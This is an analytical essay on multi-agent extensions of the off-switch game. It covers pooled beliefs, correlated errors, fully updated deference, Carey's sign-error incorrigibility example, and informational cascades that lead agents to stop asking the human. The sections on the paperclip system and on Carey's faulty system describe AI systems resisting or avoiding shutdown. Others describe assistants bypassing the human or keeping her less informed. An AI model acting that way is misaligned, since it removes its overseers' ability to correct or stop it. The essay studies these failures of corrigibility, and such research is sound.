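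For example, suppose the prior again has mean 0 and variance 1, and nine agents with the same correlation serve a human with β = 0.1. They wait 97% of the time if they account for the correlation, but only 34% of the time if they assume independence. Agents that assume independence expect fewer than 1% of the actions they take without asking to be harmful, but about 11% are.

Agents can also count a shared prior twice. Suppose two agents share a prior with mean 0.3 and variance 1, and neither has any evidence. Each would wait for a human with β = 1. If they exchange estimates and treat them as two independent findings, they get a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.5. The limit falls to 0.25, which is below their mean, so they act even though neither has learned anything. They can avoid this by exchanging evidence instead of conclusions, as long as they can tell where each piece of evidence came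 from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about the overconfidence that results when a designer sets a single agent's uncertainty too low. In these examples, each agent judges its own uncertainty correctly, and the overconfidence appears only when the agents combine their beliefs, so testing them one at a time would not reveal it.

Some uncertainty remains however many agents are watching, because the human's behaviour does not reveal everything about her goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a case of this for an observer with two hypotheses about what a person wants. If every action that is optimal under her true goal is also optimal under the other one, then seeing her act cannot make the observer certain of the true goal, even if she makes no mistakes. For example, if a woman's shortest walk to work is also the quietest, ten agents that watch her on a hundred mornings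 still cannot tell whether she cares about distance or noise. If roadworks then make the short route loud, the agents have a good reason to ask her which route to plan. Pooling does not weaken this reason, provided that the agents recognise that none of their hundred observations helps distinguish the two goals.

### An assistant with nothing left to learn

In all these calculations, an agent defers because it has something to learn and stops deferring once it has learned enough. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, used this to object to the whole approach of Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which hopes to make AI systems safe by having them learn what humans want while remaining uncertain about it. MIRI calls its objection the "problem of fully updated deference".

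Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that sets out both sides, explains the objection with a deliberately silly example. An AI system has three equally likely theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The system concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two theories is right. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, and if it makes half of each, it achieves only half of what was possible. If it lets itself be switched off, the humans will pursue what they want. The system should therefore accept shutdown if the humans will achieve more than half of what it could have achieved had it known the right theory. If a million theories remained instead of two, a guess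 would be nearly worthless, and the system should defer even to very ineffective humans.

The objection is that the system can instead refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. By the system's own standards, this is better than either guessing or shutting down. It may only have to ask the humans a question to find out, and after that it no longer needs them.

This would be harmless if the system ended up with the right goal, but in the example it considers only paperclips and staples, and people want neither. Learning more moves it closer to the best of its own theories, none of which is good. According to the post, Yudkowsky argues that a flawed rule for learning human values gives no protection just because it refers to humans. If the rule leads to the wrong goal, the system will follow the rule until it settles on that goal, and then pursue it.

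Russell disagreed on several points. He argued that a method for learning human values is real progress over writing them down by hand, just as an algorithm for finding square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky accepted this but denied that it made the system any easier to shut down. Russell also argued that the system would let itself be switched off, because it would start with a weak prior and converge only gradually, and until then it would defer for the reasons given in the original off-switch game.

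How long "in the meantime" lasts depends partly on how many agents are learning. In the normal model, the earlier agent with an estimate of 0.4 and a variance of 1 expects 0.43 from waiting for a human with β = 1, but 0.53 from consulting one equally well-informed peer and then deciding without the human. It would expect 0.63 if it could learn u exactly. With β = 0.1, it expects 0.62 from waiting for the human, slightly more than the 0.61 it expects from consulting nine such peers instead.

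The paperclip system has to resist shutdown to keep learning. An agent in a group may not need to, because other agents may already have the information it lacks. It can become confident about the human's wishes before she reaches for the switch, through exchanges that look entirely cooperative. But pooling also removes one motive for resisting, because less is lost when the human switches off an agent whose peers already have its evidence. That motive returns if she wants to switch off the whole group.

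### A fault that evidence cannot correct

Carey (2017) makes a related argument with a worked example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on her preferences. She knows which value is correct and can tell the system what to do.

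There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error. The faulty system assigns the right probability to each case, but it calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52 when it should be 2 − 52. It therefore values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5% of games, the system is faulty and the action is disastrous. These games alone lower the average result by 2.5. No game can yield more than 2, so the human loses on average however well she plays.

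Adding an off switch that the system can choose to obey does not help, because the faulty system expects no benefit from obeying and continues. Carey then considers a system whose programmers have hard-coded it to shut down on command. This works, and the human can now expect 0.9. But if the system can avoid situations in which she could give the command, the faulty version will do so.

Changing the rewards does not reliably fix this either. If the system receives a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gets nothing. If the reward for shutting down exactly equals what the system would have expected from continuing, even a tiny side benefit of avoiding the switch is enough to make the system avoid it.

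More evidence about the human's preferences makes the fault worse. Before it learns anything, the faulty system expects 28 from the risky action, the average of 2 and 54. If it learns that the action is worth -50 to the human, it expects 54. Carey did not consider groups, but his numbers imply that identical faulty systems that pooled their evidence would assign the risky action the highest value when it was most harmful.

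Comparing conclusions could help more than pooling evidence. If three systems had independent 10% chances of the fault, the chance that at least two were faulty would be only 2.8%, so the majority would usually be right. If all three ran the same code, they would always agree, and the chance that at least two were faulty would be 10%.

A good prediction record does not rule out every fault. Carey discusses a 2017 proposal in which a system follows the human's orders for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts them, and acts on its own only if the model does well. He imagines a system that cannot tell two actions apart. During the trial, the human repeatedly chooses what looks to the system like a single action, so its predictions appear perfect. When it later acts on its own, it always performs the worse of the two. Several systems with the same fault could all pass the trial,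 so comparing their records would not reveal it.

Carey concluded that shutdown should not depend on the whole system being free of errors. He called for a small, simple module whose code programmers could verify. When it received a shutdown command, the module would override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, even if its prior or reward function was wrong. He thought this was feasible but did not show how to build it.

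### Is it wrong for a well-informed group to stop asking?

Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent with a correct model is right to stop waiting. Carey explains that a result by Milli and colleagues shows that a system with correct beliefs does no expected harm when it departs from the human's orders. It would overrule her only because it expects her to be making a mistake.

We can use the normal model to compare how much the human gains when different parties make the decision. The prior again has mean 0 and variance 1, s² = 1, and the agents' errors are independent. If every decision were correct, the average payoff would be 0.40.

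| Who decides | Average payoff if β = 1 | Average payoff if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The human, every time | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| One agent, without asking | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Nine pooled agents, without asking | 0.38 | 0.38 |

An error-prone human is much better off if the nine agents decide for her. A fairly reliable human does slightly better by deciding everything herself, but she doesn't need to, because the average payoff is still about 0.39 if the agents follow the threshold rule and ask her in only 40% of cases. The group asks less often than a single agent would, but that doesn't seem to make it unsafe, since it almost certainly knows the answers to the questions it leaves out.

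This defence depends on the agents correctly judging how correlated their errors are. If the errors have the correlation of 0.5 used earlier but nine agents assume they are independent, the group brings the reliable human an average of only 0.37, slightly less than she would get by deciding everything herself. The agents would not notice the shortfall from their own calculations.

Carey responds that a shutdown button exists for the occasions when every other assurance has failed. A proof that assumes a correct model does not cover those occasions. Any design, including a hard-coded switch, can fail if its programmers make mistakes. But a switch needs only a small part of the system to work, while deference based on uncertainty needs the prior, the reward function and the model of the human to be at least roughly right.

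Pooling strengthens both the case for acting without asking and the case for deferring, and which gains more depends on whether the agents' errors are independent or shared. If the errors are independent, a large group knows more than its members, so the human loses little when the group stops asking. Shared errors make the group surer without making it more accurate. Suppose every agent overestimates an action's value by 0.3 and the true value is −0.1. Their pooled estimate will tend towards 0.2. With a flat prior, s² = 1 and β = 1, two agents with that estimate would still wait, because their limit is 0.25, but three would act, because their limit is 0.17.

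The agents cannot detect this kind of error by comparing their signals, which agree just as well as they would if the action were really worth 0.2. The human could correct them only if they asked her, but they see less reason to ask as more of them agree.

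## Does it matter whether the agents inform one another or the human?

In the pooling examples, the human already knew exactly what the action was worth, so the agents had nothing to tell her. In practice, an assistant often knows things the human doesn't, such as whether the code it wants to run will work on her computer. Telling her can improve her decision, while telling another agent may remove the need to ask her.

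In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied a human and a single assistant who each observe only part of a randomly chosen state of the world. The moves are then the same as in the original off-switch game. The two share a payoff and a prior, there is no penalty for asking, and the human always makes the best choice she can with what she knows.

Garber and colleagues look for the best joint plan, meaning the pair of rules, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff. Because the players share a payoff, a best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium. If either player could raise that payoff by changing only its own rule, the plan would not be the best.

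### The File Deletion Game

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant got code for the job from another agent and checked it. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

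| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits, the human can base her decision only on her version. On version 1.0, she expects −1 from running the code, the average of 3 and −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects 2, so she approves. She approves half the time and gains 2 on average when she does, so the plan's expected payoff is 1.

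In the best plan, which earns 7/4, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human follows the same rule as before, approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0. This rule is right for modern code but wrong for legacy code, which she would stop where it works and approve where it fails. With legacy code, the assistant therefore expects −0.5 from waiting and 1 from acting. It would act even if the two had agreed that it should always wait, so always waiting is not an equilibrium.

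In the two-agent game of Agrawal and colleagues, every failure came from human error. Here the human makes no errors, but the assistant bypasses her because it knows a fact that she doesn't.

### More information, less waiting

The problem disappears when one player knows at least as much as the other, even if neither knows everything. If the assistant's observation adds nothing to the human's, perhaps because it sees a less precise version of what she sees, there is at least one optimal plan in which the assistant always waits. If her observation adds nothing to the assistant's, there is at least one in which it never waits. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the agent knew nothing about the action's value that the human didn't know.

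Between these extremes, extra information never lowers the payoff of the best plan. Garber and colleagues derive this from a theorem in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010), which roughly extends Good's theorem from a single decision-maker to a team. The theorem covers only comparisons where noise blurs each player's information separately. Without this restriction, players who know less between them can do better. Suppose the state consists of two digits, each 1 or 2, and the action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If each player sees one digit, the best plan earns 0.75. If the human sees only whether the digits differ and the assistant sees nothing, the assistant always waits and the plan earns 1, because the human knows whether the action is worth taking.

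A variant of the File Deletion Game shows that the payoff can rise without more waiting. The variant has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she stops the code on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and approves it on version 2.0. The assistant always waits, and the plan earns 1. If she sees the full version number, she can also approve the code on version 1.1, where it helps on average. But this makes her decisions worse when the assistant has code A, because she now approves it on version 1.1, where it does harm, and still stops it on version 1.0, where it helps. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, and this plan earns 4/3. If the assistant had still always waited,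 the better-informed human would have earned 7/6, which is also more than 1.

Giving an assistant less information can also make it wait less, so it is not a reliable way to make an assistant wait more. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. Fixing them always helps a novice, but it helps an expert only if there are many bugs. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs goes ahead when there are many and otherwise waits. If it cannot tell some from many, it goes ahead in both cases and waits only when there are few.

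### What the human learns from being asked

A human who knows the assistant's plan can learn from its waiting. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant waits only when the code is modern, so if it waits, she can infer that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues interpret waiting as an implicit one-bit message. When either player learns more, the most useful information to convey with that bit may change, and the assistant may then wait less often.

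The signal cannot be the whole explanation, because in the File Deletion Game the human would approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0 even without it. Garber and colleagues also studied a human who draws no conclusions from being asked, and found that making the human better informed or the assistant less informed can still make the assistant wait less. More information can even harm such a human. In one of their examples, learning more detail makes her stop an action that the assistant could have screened for her, and the payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An assistant serving her would have a reason to keep her less informed.

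In other cases the outcome depends on how the human interprets the question. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the human operator can't see from the floor. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the grab is hazardous. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects to gain 49 and would let the robot go ahead. If she doesn't take a question as a warning, asking won't change her mind and carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

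If she understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it. Asking is worthwhile even though the robot is only 50% sure that she is the kind of operator who would lose 840, because the plan gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average compared with never asking. Tong also partly analyzes repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn when to step in from outcomes or earlier questions.

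Garber and colleagues add a round of cheap talk before anyone moves, which can remove the guesswork. A larger vocabulary never lowers the best payoff, because the players can ignore the extra messages. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, some best plan has it always wait. If the human can report everything she has seen, some best plan has it never wait. In the File Deletion Game, it is enough for the assistant to tell the human that the code is modern, or for her to tell it that she has version 2.0. The code then runs exactly when it is compatible, which earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

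Partial reports are less predictable. In one of their constructions, the assistant may see any of three things, two of which can be as rare as one likes:

- With no messages, it always waits, and the plan earns 7.5.
- With two messages, it can wait in the two rare cases, use the messages to tell the human which one has occurred, and act without asking in the common case. This earns 9.75.
- With three messages, it can report everything and always wait, which earns 10.25.

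One extra message can thus turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never waits. But the published proof omits a tie. With two messages, the assistant can also earn 9.75 by always waiting and using the same message for the common case and one of the rare ones. The claim still holds, because raising the assistant's smallest positive payoff in the common case by half breaks the tie in favour of acting.

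### Adding a second assistant

Garber and colleagues analyse only one assistant, although they note that their basic results about best plans carry over to more players. The two-assistant version of their game below is new, and its numbers are not published results.

Suppose that several assistants have a common payoff and a common prior, can tell each other everything they have seen, and must decide on a single action. The group can carry out any plan that a single assistant with all their observations could, because they can share what they have seen and let one of them act. That single assistant could also carry out any plan the group could, so the best plan is the same for both. If the group's combined observations include everything the human has seen, at least one of their best plans never involves asking her, even if each assistant knows less than she does.

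We can add a second assistant, the system assistant, to the File Deletion Game. The code assistant still knows the type of code and is the only one that can run it. The system assistant knows which version the human has but cannot see the code.

| Who tells whom | Best plan | When the human decides | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells anyone | The code assistant runs legacy code and waits with modern code | Half the time | 1.75 |
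| The assistants tell each other | They run compatible code and discard the rest | Never | 2 |
| The code assistant tells the human | It always waits | Always | 2 |

The two exchanges are equally valuable. The system assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, so the missing fact is the type of code, which is as useful to her as to the system assistant. Whether the group defers therefore depends on who learns it.

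As a middle option, the assistants could tell each other what they know, discard incompatible code and ask the human about the rest. If she knows they do this, she approves everything they send her, and the plan again earns 2. She formally makes the final decision, but her approval adds nothing to their screening. If she doesn't realise they have screened the code, she still refuses all code on version 1.0, and the plan earns only 1.25.

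Within the model, she has no reason to care which of the plans that earn 2 the assistants follow. Garber and colleagues argue that shutdown incentives still matter, because a payoff function may leave out part of what a person wants. The plans also differ in how they cope with errors. Suppose the system assistant misreads the version 10% of the time. Each misreading makes the assistants run exactly the code that fails, which is worth −1.5 on average, so their plan earns

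0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 1.65.

The plan in which the code assistant informs the human still earns 2, because she knows her own version firsthand. If the assistants knew about the errors, they would prefer to ask her as long as asking did not lower the payoff. If they trusted the system assistant completely, they would see no advantage in asking her. Neither plan protects her from a code assistant that misreads the code.

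The human can keep deciding well only if what the assistants know reaches her in a form she can use. To guarantee that the assistant can always wait, there must be enough messages to report every observation. With two types of code, reporting everything is easy. If ten assistants had each checked twenty yes-or-no facts, the human would have to read 200 answers, though the assistants could probably exchange them among themselves in a moment. A summary would be shorter, but the assistants would have to judge which facts mattered to her.

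In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi approaches the partially observable game differently, by ranking an agent's goals in strict order, with deference first and task reward last. He claims that this makes the agent exactly corrigible in a single round. How such a ranking affects reward depends on what the human gets to know. In the one-assistant File Deletion Game, an assistant that always waited in silence would earn 0.75 less than under the best silent plan, while one that always waited and also told the human the type of code would earn 0.25 more than under that plan.

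### When asking is not free

The plans tie at 2 only because the model ignores the demands on the human's attention. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that she has to listen to each proposal and think about it while the assistant waits. A household robot that asked permission before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate would be so annoying that it would be practically useless. The best assistant will therefore sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking. Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call this incorrigible, since the assistant still values her feedback and shuts down when she tells it to.

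Any penalty for asking the human breaks the tie in favor of the assistants informing each other. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 and messages between assistants carry none, the plan that always asks her earns 1.9, while assistants that inform each other still earn 2. In the original File Deletion Game, when the code is modern, the lone assistant expects 2.5 from waiting and 0 from either alternative, so it keeps asking until the penalty exceeds 2.5. Adding an assistant that shares its knowledge of the version reduces that limit to zero.

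The limit rises again if the human knows something that no assistant knows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she still needs the files, in which case deleting them is worth −10 to her. Assistants that have found compatible code and told her it is compatible now gain 10 × 0.1 = 1 by asking before they run it, so they ask as long as the penalty for a question is less than 1. If observing her habits lowers their estimate of that chance to 1%, they stop asking once the penalty exceeds 0.1.

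Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also consider costly communication in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. Longer messages from the human about her preferences cost more. The cost of what she has already sent doesn't affect the robot's choice, because it is the same whatever the robot does next, but waiting requires one more message. The robot waits only if it expects her decision to improve the outcome by more than that message costs. A robot certain of her preferences therefore never waits, even if she is perfectly rational. The same is true of the two assistants that know both the version and the code.

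They advise a human who values her off switch not to penalise messages to the robot. They also show that she usually has no reason to mislead it, because it is trying to maximise her payoff. Whether the agents have reasons to mislead each other is a separate problem. A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), uses a similar game but makes a shutdown command part of the human's message. The robot can then block or cause its own shutdown, so the model also covers whether it obeys a command it did not ask for.

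Designers may be able to influence how much of a burden asking is. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model many rounds in which an agent chooses whether to ask and a human chooses whether to check its proposal. They prove that, under certain conditions on the agent's and human's incentives, including that asking is a burden, the human is never worse off when the agent gains by acting more independently. They suggest that designers set the burdens and penalties so that these conditions hold. This protects the human's payoff but doesn't keep her involved in decisions. For example, two fully informed assistants that stop asking save her 0.1 each time and never run the wrong code, but she no longer decides anything. In Overman and Bayati's model, as in the off-switch game, she cannot override an agent that chooses not to ask.

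### Finding the best plan

The File Deletion Game lasts one round, which removes another reason to avoid shutdown. Freedman and Gleave consider a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 to the human and the other worth 1. If the assistant proposes the harmful action first and she tells it to shut down, it can infer that this action is bad, but it stays on because it still has 99 rounds to find out about the other. They suggest letting her tell the assistant to wait, so that she can reject a proposal without ending the game. If she still chooses shutdown, the assistant has no reason to resist.

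Garber and colleagues also assume that the players find the best joint plan. They prove that deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the number of possible observations grows. Real assistants may settle for a worse plan and wait more or less often than the best plan requires. The problem becomes much easier if the human draws no conclusions from being asked. Her rule then depends only on what she has seen herself, and the assistant can quickly calculate its best response.

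Garber and colleagues leave open how often extra information reduces waiting outside their constructed examples. The two-assistant result requires no unusual payoffs, only that the assistants together know everything relevant that the human knows and can communicate with each other more easily than with her.

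## What does an agent learn from seeing the human approve or stop a peer?

In the original off-switch game, the human's decision is evidence about what she wants, but the agent sees it only after making its own choice. When several agents serve her, a peer that has yet to choose can still use that evidence. For example, if a manager has just approved one agent's email to customers, a second agent with a similar email has some evidence about whether she would approve its email too. Suppose the agents take turns and each sees every decision the human has made so far. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, the agents instead choose simultaneously.

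### How people stop learning from one another

The economics paper *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a similar situation among people, in which 100 diners choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one diner whose hint favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner can tell what the first one's hint was. It cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% chance and chooses A too. Since she would have chosen A whatever her hint, the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up in A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

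*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this pattern an informational cascade. A cascade begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on their own information. In the paper's simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the first two adopt it, the third does too, even if their private signal is against it, and so does everyone after that. When signals are right 75% of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice about 19% of the time. If people could also see each other's signals, they would eventually make the right choice.

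Unlike the diners, agents that watch a human have no private hints in the simplest case. Their only new evidence is the human's answers when somebody asks her, and every agent sees those answers. They can still stop learning, because they get no new evidence once nobody asks her.

### Why two approvals can be enough

The off-switch version of a cascade below is a new derivation, so its numbers are not published results. Each agent in turn has its own action, and all the actions have the same unknown value u to the human. The prior on u is symmetric around zero, so a benefit of any size is as likely as a harm of that size. As before, the human approves with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), and her mistakes are independent across decisions. Each agent considers only the value of its own action.

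Suppose she has approved k times and stopped an agent j times.

1. By Bayes' rule, the next agent's belief about u is proportional to the prior multiplied by p^k (1 − p)^j.
2. Acting and waiting differ only if she would press the switch, which happens with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore better if u(1 − p) is positive on average under the agent's current belief.
3. Putting these together, acting is better if E[u p^k (1 − p)^(j+1)] is positive, where E is the average under the original prior.
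4. To find the sign, pair each benefit x with the equally likely harm −x. If she approves the benefit with probability p, she approves the harm with probability 1 − p. Each pair then contributes a positive multiple of p^k (1 − p)^(j+1) − (1 − p)^k p^(j+1). Since p is above one half for a benefit, this is positive if k is greater than j + 1, zero if they are equal and negative otherwise.

An agent is therefore indifferent between acting and waiting when approvals lead shutdowns by one, and strictly prefers to act once they lead by two. By the same argument in reverse, it is indifferent between switching itself off and waiting when shutdowns lead by one, and strictly prefers to switch itself off once they lead by two.

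Asking helps only if a shutdown would change the agent's mind. If approvals outnumber shutdowns by two, one more shutdown would still leave approvals ahead by one, and the agent would still expect the action to do more good than harm. It would think the shutdown was probably a mistake, so it does better to act without asking than to risk one. If approvals lead by one, a shutdown would leave the evidence evenly balanced, and stopping would neither gain nor lose anything on average.

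For example, let u be either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let β = 1.

| Approvals minus shutdowns | Chance that the action is good | Acting | Waiting | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| −1 | 27% | −0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 12% | −0.76 | −0.15 | 0 |

Once the lead reaches two in either direction, no agent asks the human again. The human then makes no more decisions, so every later agent has the same evidence and makes the same choice.

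The rule does not contain β. A more reliable human gives better answers, but the agents still stop asking her after a lead of two. The only exception is a perfectly rational human, because a single approval from her proves that the action does no harm. After that, asking and acting always have the same result.

### How often does the group settle on a harmful action?

If agents break ties by waiting, they keep asking until one side leads by two. The lead moves up or down by one with each decision, and a standard result about such random walks gives the chance that a harmful action wins:

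p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 1 / (1 + exp(2|u|/β)).

With u = −1 and β = 1, the human approves the action 27% of the time and the group settles on it about 12% of the time, which is the error rate of a single decision by a human with half the β. The group settles on the action 27% of the time when u = −0.5 but only 2% of the time when u = −2, so it is more likely to settle on a harmful action when the harm is small. It asks an average of 3.3 questions when u = −1, and the average never exceeds four, however close u is to 0.

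If agents always break ties against waiting, the first approval or shutdown determines what all later agents do, and the chance of settling on the harmful action rises from 12% to 27%. If they toss a coin instead, the chance stays at 12%, because an agent that acts at a lead of one gets no answer from the human, and the lead doesn't change until a later agent asks.

A cascade can still be better for her than answering every question. On average, she would approve 27 of 100 actions with u = −1 if she decided on each separately, while about 12 go ahead with the cascade. But there is a 12% chance that nearly all of them go ahead and an 88% chance that only a few do, and after the first few questions no agent gives her an opportunity to notice which has happened.

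### Agents that care about later agents

The diners in the restaurant example have no reason to consider what the people behind them can learn from their choices. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality". He shows that, in a large enough population, people who do not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

Assistants with a common payoff should care more than diners do about what later agents learn. An answer given to one agent can improve the choices of all the agents after it, and the human benefits from each of those choices. The lead of two is therefore the right stopping point only for an agent that ignores everyone after it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), notes that altruistic individuals could use their actions to pass information on efficiently.

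In the example where u is 1 or −1, we can compare several rules for a line of 100 agents by their average total value to the human. Always choosing correctly would give an average of 50.

| When agents stop asking | Average total value | Chance of settling on the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 23.1 | – |
| At a lead of two | 37.6 | 12% |
| At a lead of five | 46.5 | 0.7% |

A lead of five is the best fixed stopping point here. Agents that valued all 100 actions would ask roughly eleven questions instead of three. They would still stop eventually, because each extra question risks another mistake and there is less doubt left to settle.

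Hiding the human's decisions from some agents has a similar effect. If the first nine agents cannot see the human's decisions about their peers, all nine wait, because each has only the prior. Later agents see all nine decisions and follow the usual rule. With u = −1 and β = 1, the chance that the agents settle on the harmful action falls from 12% to about 4%.

### A human who repeats her mistakes

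Treating the human's mistakes as independent is optimistic. A manager who misreads a customer list will probably misread it again when the next agent asks, so her second approval adds little evidence beyond the first.

In the extreme case, she decides once and repeats her answer every time. After the first approval, an agent that knew this would be indifferent between acting and asking again, because it would be sure of the reply. Agents that assume her mistakes are independent would treat the second approval as new evidence. In the example, they would be 88% sure that the action was good when they should be 73% sure, and they would settle on a harmful action 27% of the time instead of 12%.

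She might also consistently misjudge the action, even though her decisions vary. If she mistakes a harm of 1 for a benefit of 1, she approves the action 73% of the time, and the group settles on taking it 88% of the time. Asking her every time would not prevent most of the harm, but it would let her stop later actions once she found her mistake. Agents that have stopped asking won't learn that she has changed her mind unless she has another way to tell them.

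### Actions and priors that differ

Two agents rarely propose exactly the same action. A human who has approved deleting temporary files may object to deleting old logs. If the values of the two actions were unrelated, her first decision would be irrelevant to the second agent, which would wait as if it had not seen that decision.

Most cases fall in between. Suppose that earlier agents' actions all had the same value, 1 or −1, and that a new agent thinks its own action has that value too with probability r and is otherwise equally likely to be good or bad. With β = 1, the agent acts without asking only if it is more than 73% sure that the action is good. Its confidence cannot exceed (1 + r)/2, so if r is below about 46%, it will keep asking however many approvals it has seen. If r is 80%, two more approvals than stops are enough, as before. Whether an agent defers may therefore depend less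 on how often the human has approved than on how similar the agent thinks the cases are.

A prior that favours the action also changes the number of approvals needed. For a normal prior with mean μ and variance σ², the agent acts when

(approvals − shutdowns) + 2μβ/σ² > 1.

A favourable mean has the same effect as seeing extra approvals. If the agent has seen no decisions, the condition is the single-agent threshold. The earlier agent with μ = 0.4, σ = 1 and β = 1 waits when it is alone, but its mean counts as 0.8 of an approval, so it acts after seeing one. It would switch itself off after seeing two more shutdowns than approvals. A group that starts with this belief settles on an action worth −1 about 33% of the time, which is more often than the human would approve it if they asked her once.

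### Watching a peer without knowing its reasons

An agent may see that a peer acted without asking, but not know why. If both have seen the same decisions by the human, the agent learns nothing from the peer's behaviour. If the agent missed those decisions but knows that its peers start from a symmetric prior and follow the rule, it can infer that approvals outnumbered stops by two. In the earlier example, it should then be 88% sure that the action is good, whether it has seen one agent act or ten.

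People often fail to make this correction. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this form of double counting "correlation neglect" in their survey. In a model by Eyster and Rabin, people assume that everyone ahead of them relied only on private information, and can become very confident in a mistaken belief. An agent that made this error after seeing ten peers act would count ten approvals and be more than 99.99% sure. It would have acted even without the error, but it would now need more contrary evidence to reconsider. A correctly reasoning agent reaches the tie after evidence equivalent to one shutdown, while the mistaken agent needs the equivalent of nine.

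When the other agents have stopped asking the human, a peer that asks can be more informative than one more peer that acts. The survey illustrates this with tourists and locals choosing a restaurant. If two people go in and a third, who saw them, walks past, the third is probably a local who knows better. Similarly, an agent that suddenly goes back to asking the human may have found a problem, so the agents after it have reason to hesitate even before she replies.

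A peer's inaction is harder to interpret, because the peer may have switched itself off, been stopped by the human, or never had an action to propose. If later agents see only the actions that go ahead, they miss every shutdown. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have adopted something, but not how many rejected it or how many came before them. In a large population, the only possible cascade is towards adoption, and it happens even if adopting is a mistake. People who have some idea of their place in the order can do better, because few adoptions after a long time suggests that many people rejected it.

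The off-switch version is worse if agents do not correct for the missing shutdowns, because they keep asking until they have counted two approvals, and an error-prone human will eventually approve any action twice. With u = −1 and β = 1, this takes about seven questions on average, after which every agent acts.

Agents might instead see how their peers' actions turned out. If one action revealed u to everyone, the group could not settle on a harmful action, because the agents would learn that it was harmful the first time the human approved it. But the group could still give up on a good action, since an action that nobody takes has no outcome to observe. With u = 1 and β = 1, this would happen whenever the human mistakenly stopped the first two agents, which has a 7% chance.

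### When her wishes or her attention change

A cascade relies on the human's old decisions, and she may have changed her mind since. Suppose there is a 5% chance before each turn that u is redrawn as 1 or −1. After a lead of two, nine agents act without asking, each a little less sure than the one before, and the tenth asks. The survey describes the same pattern in models where the best choice changes at a moderate rate. Cascades still form, but they end when their evidence becomes too old.

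Such changes can also make a crowd too volatile. In the simplest model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, suppose there is a 10% chance that the truth is redrawn after the hundredth person. The truth then changes with probability 5%, but the crowd reverses its behaviour with probability above 9%, because people start using their own signals again and sometimes settle on the wrong choice.

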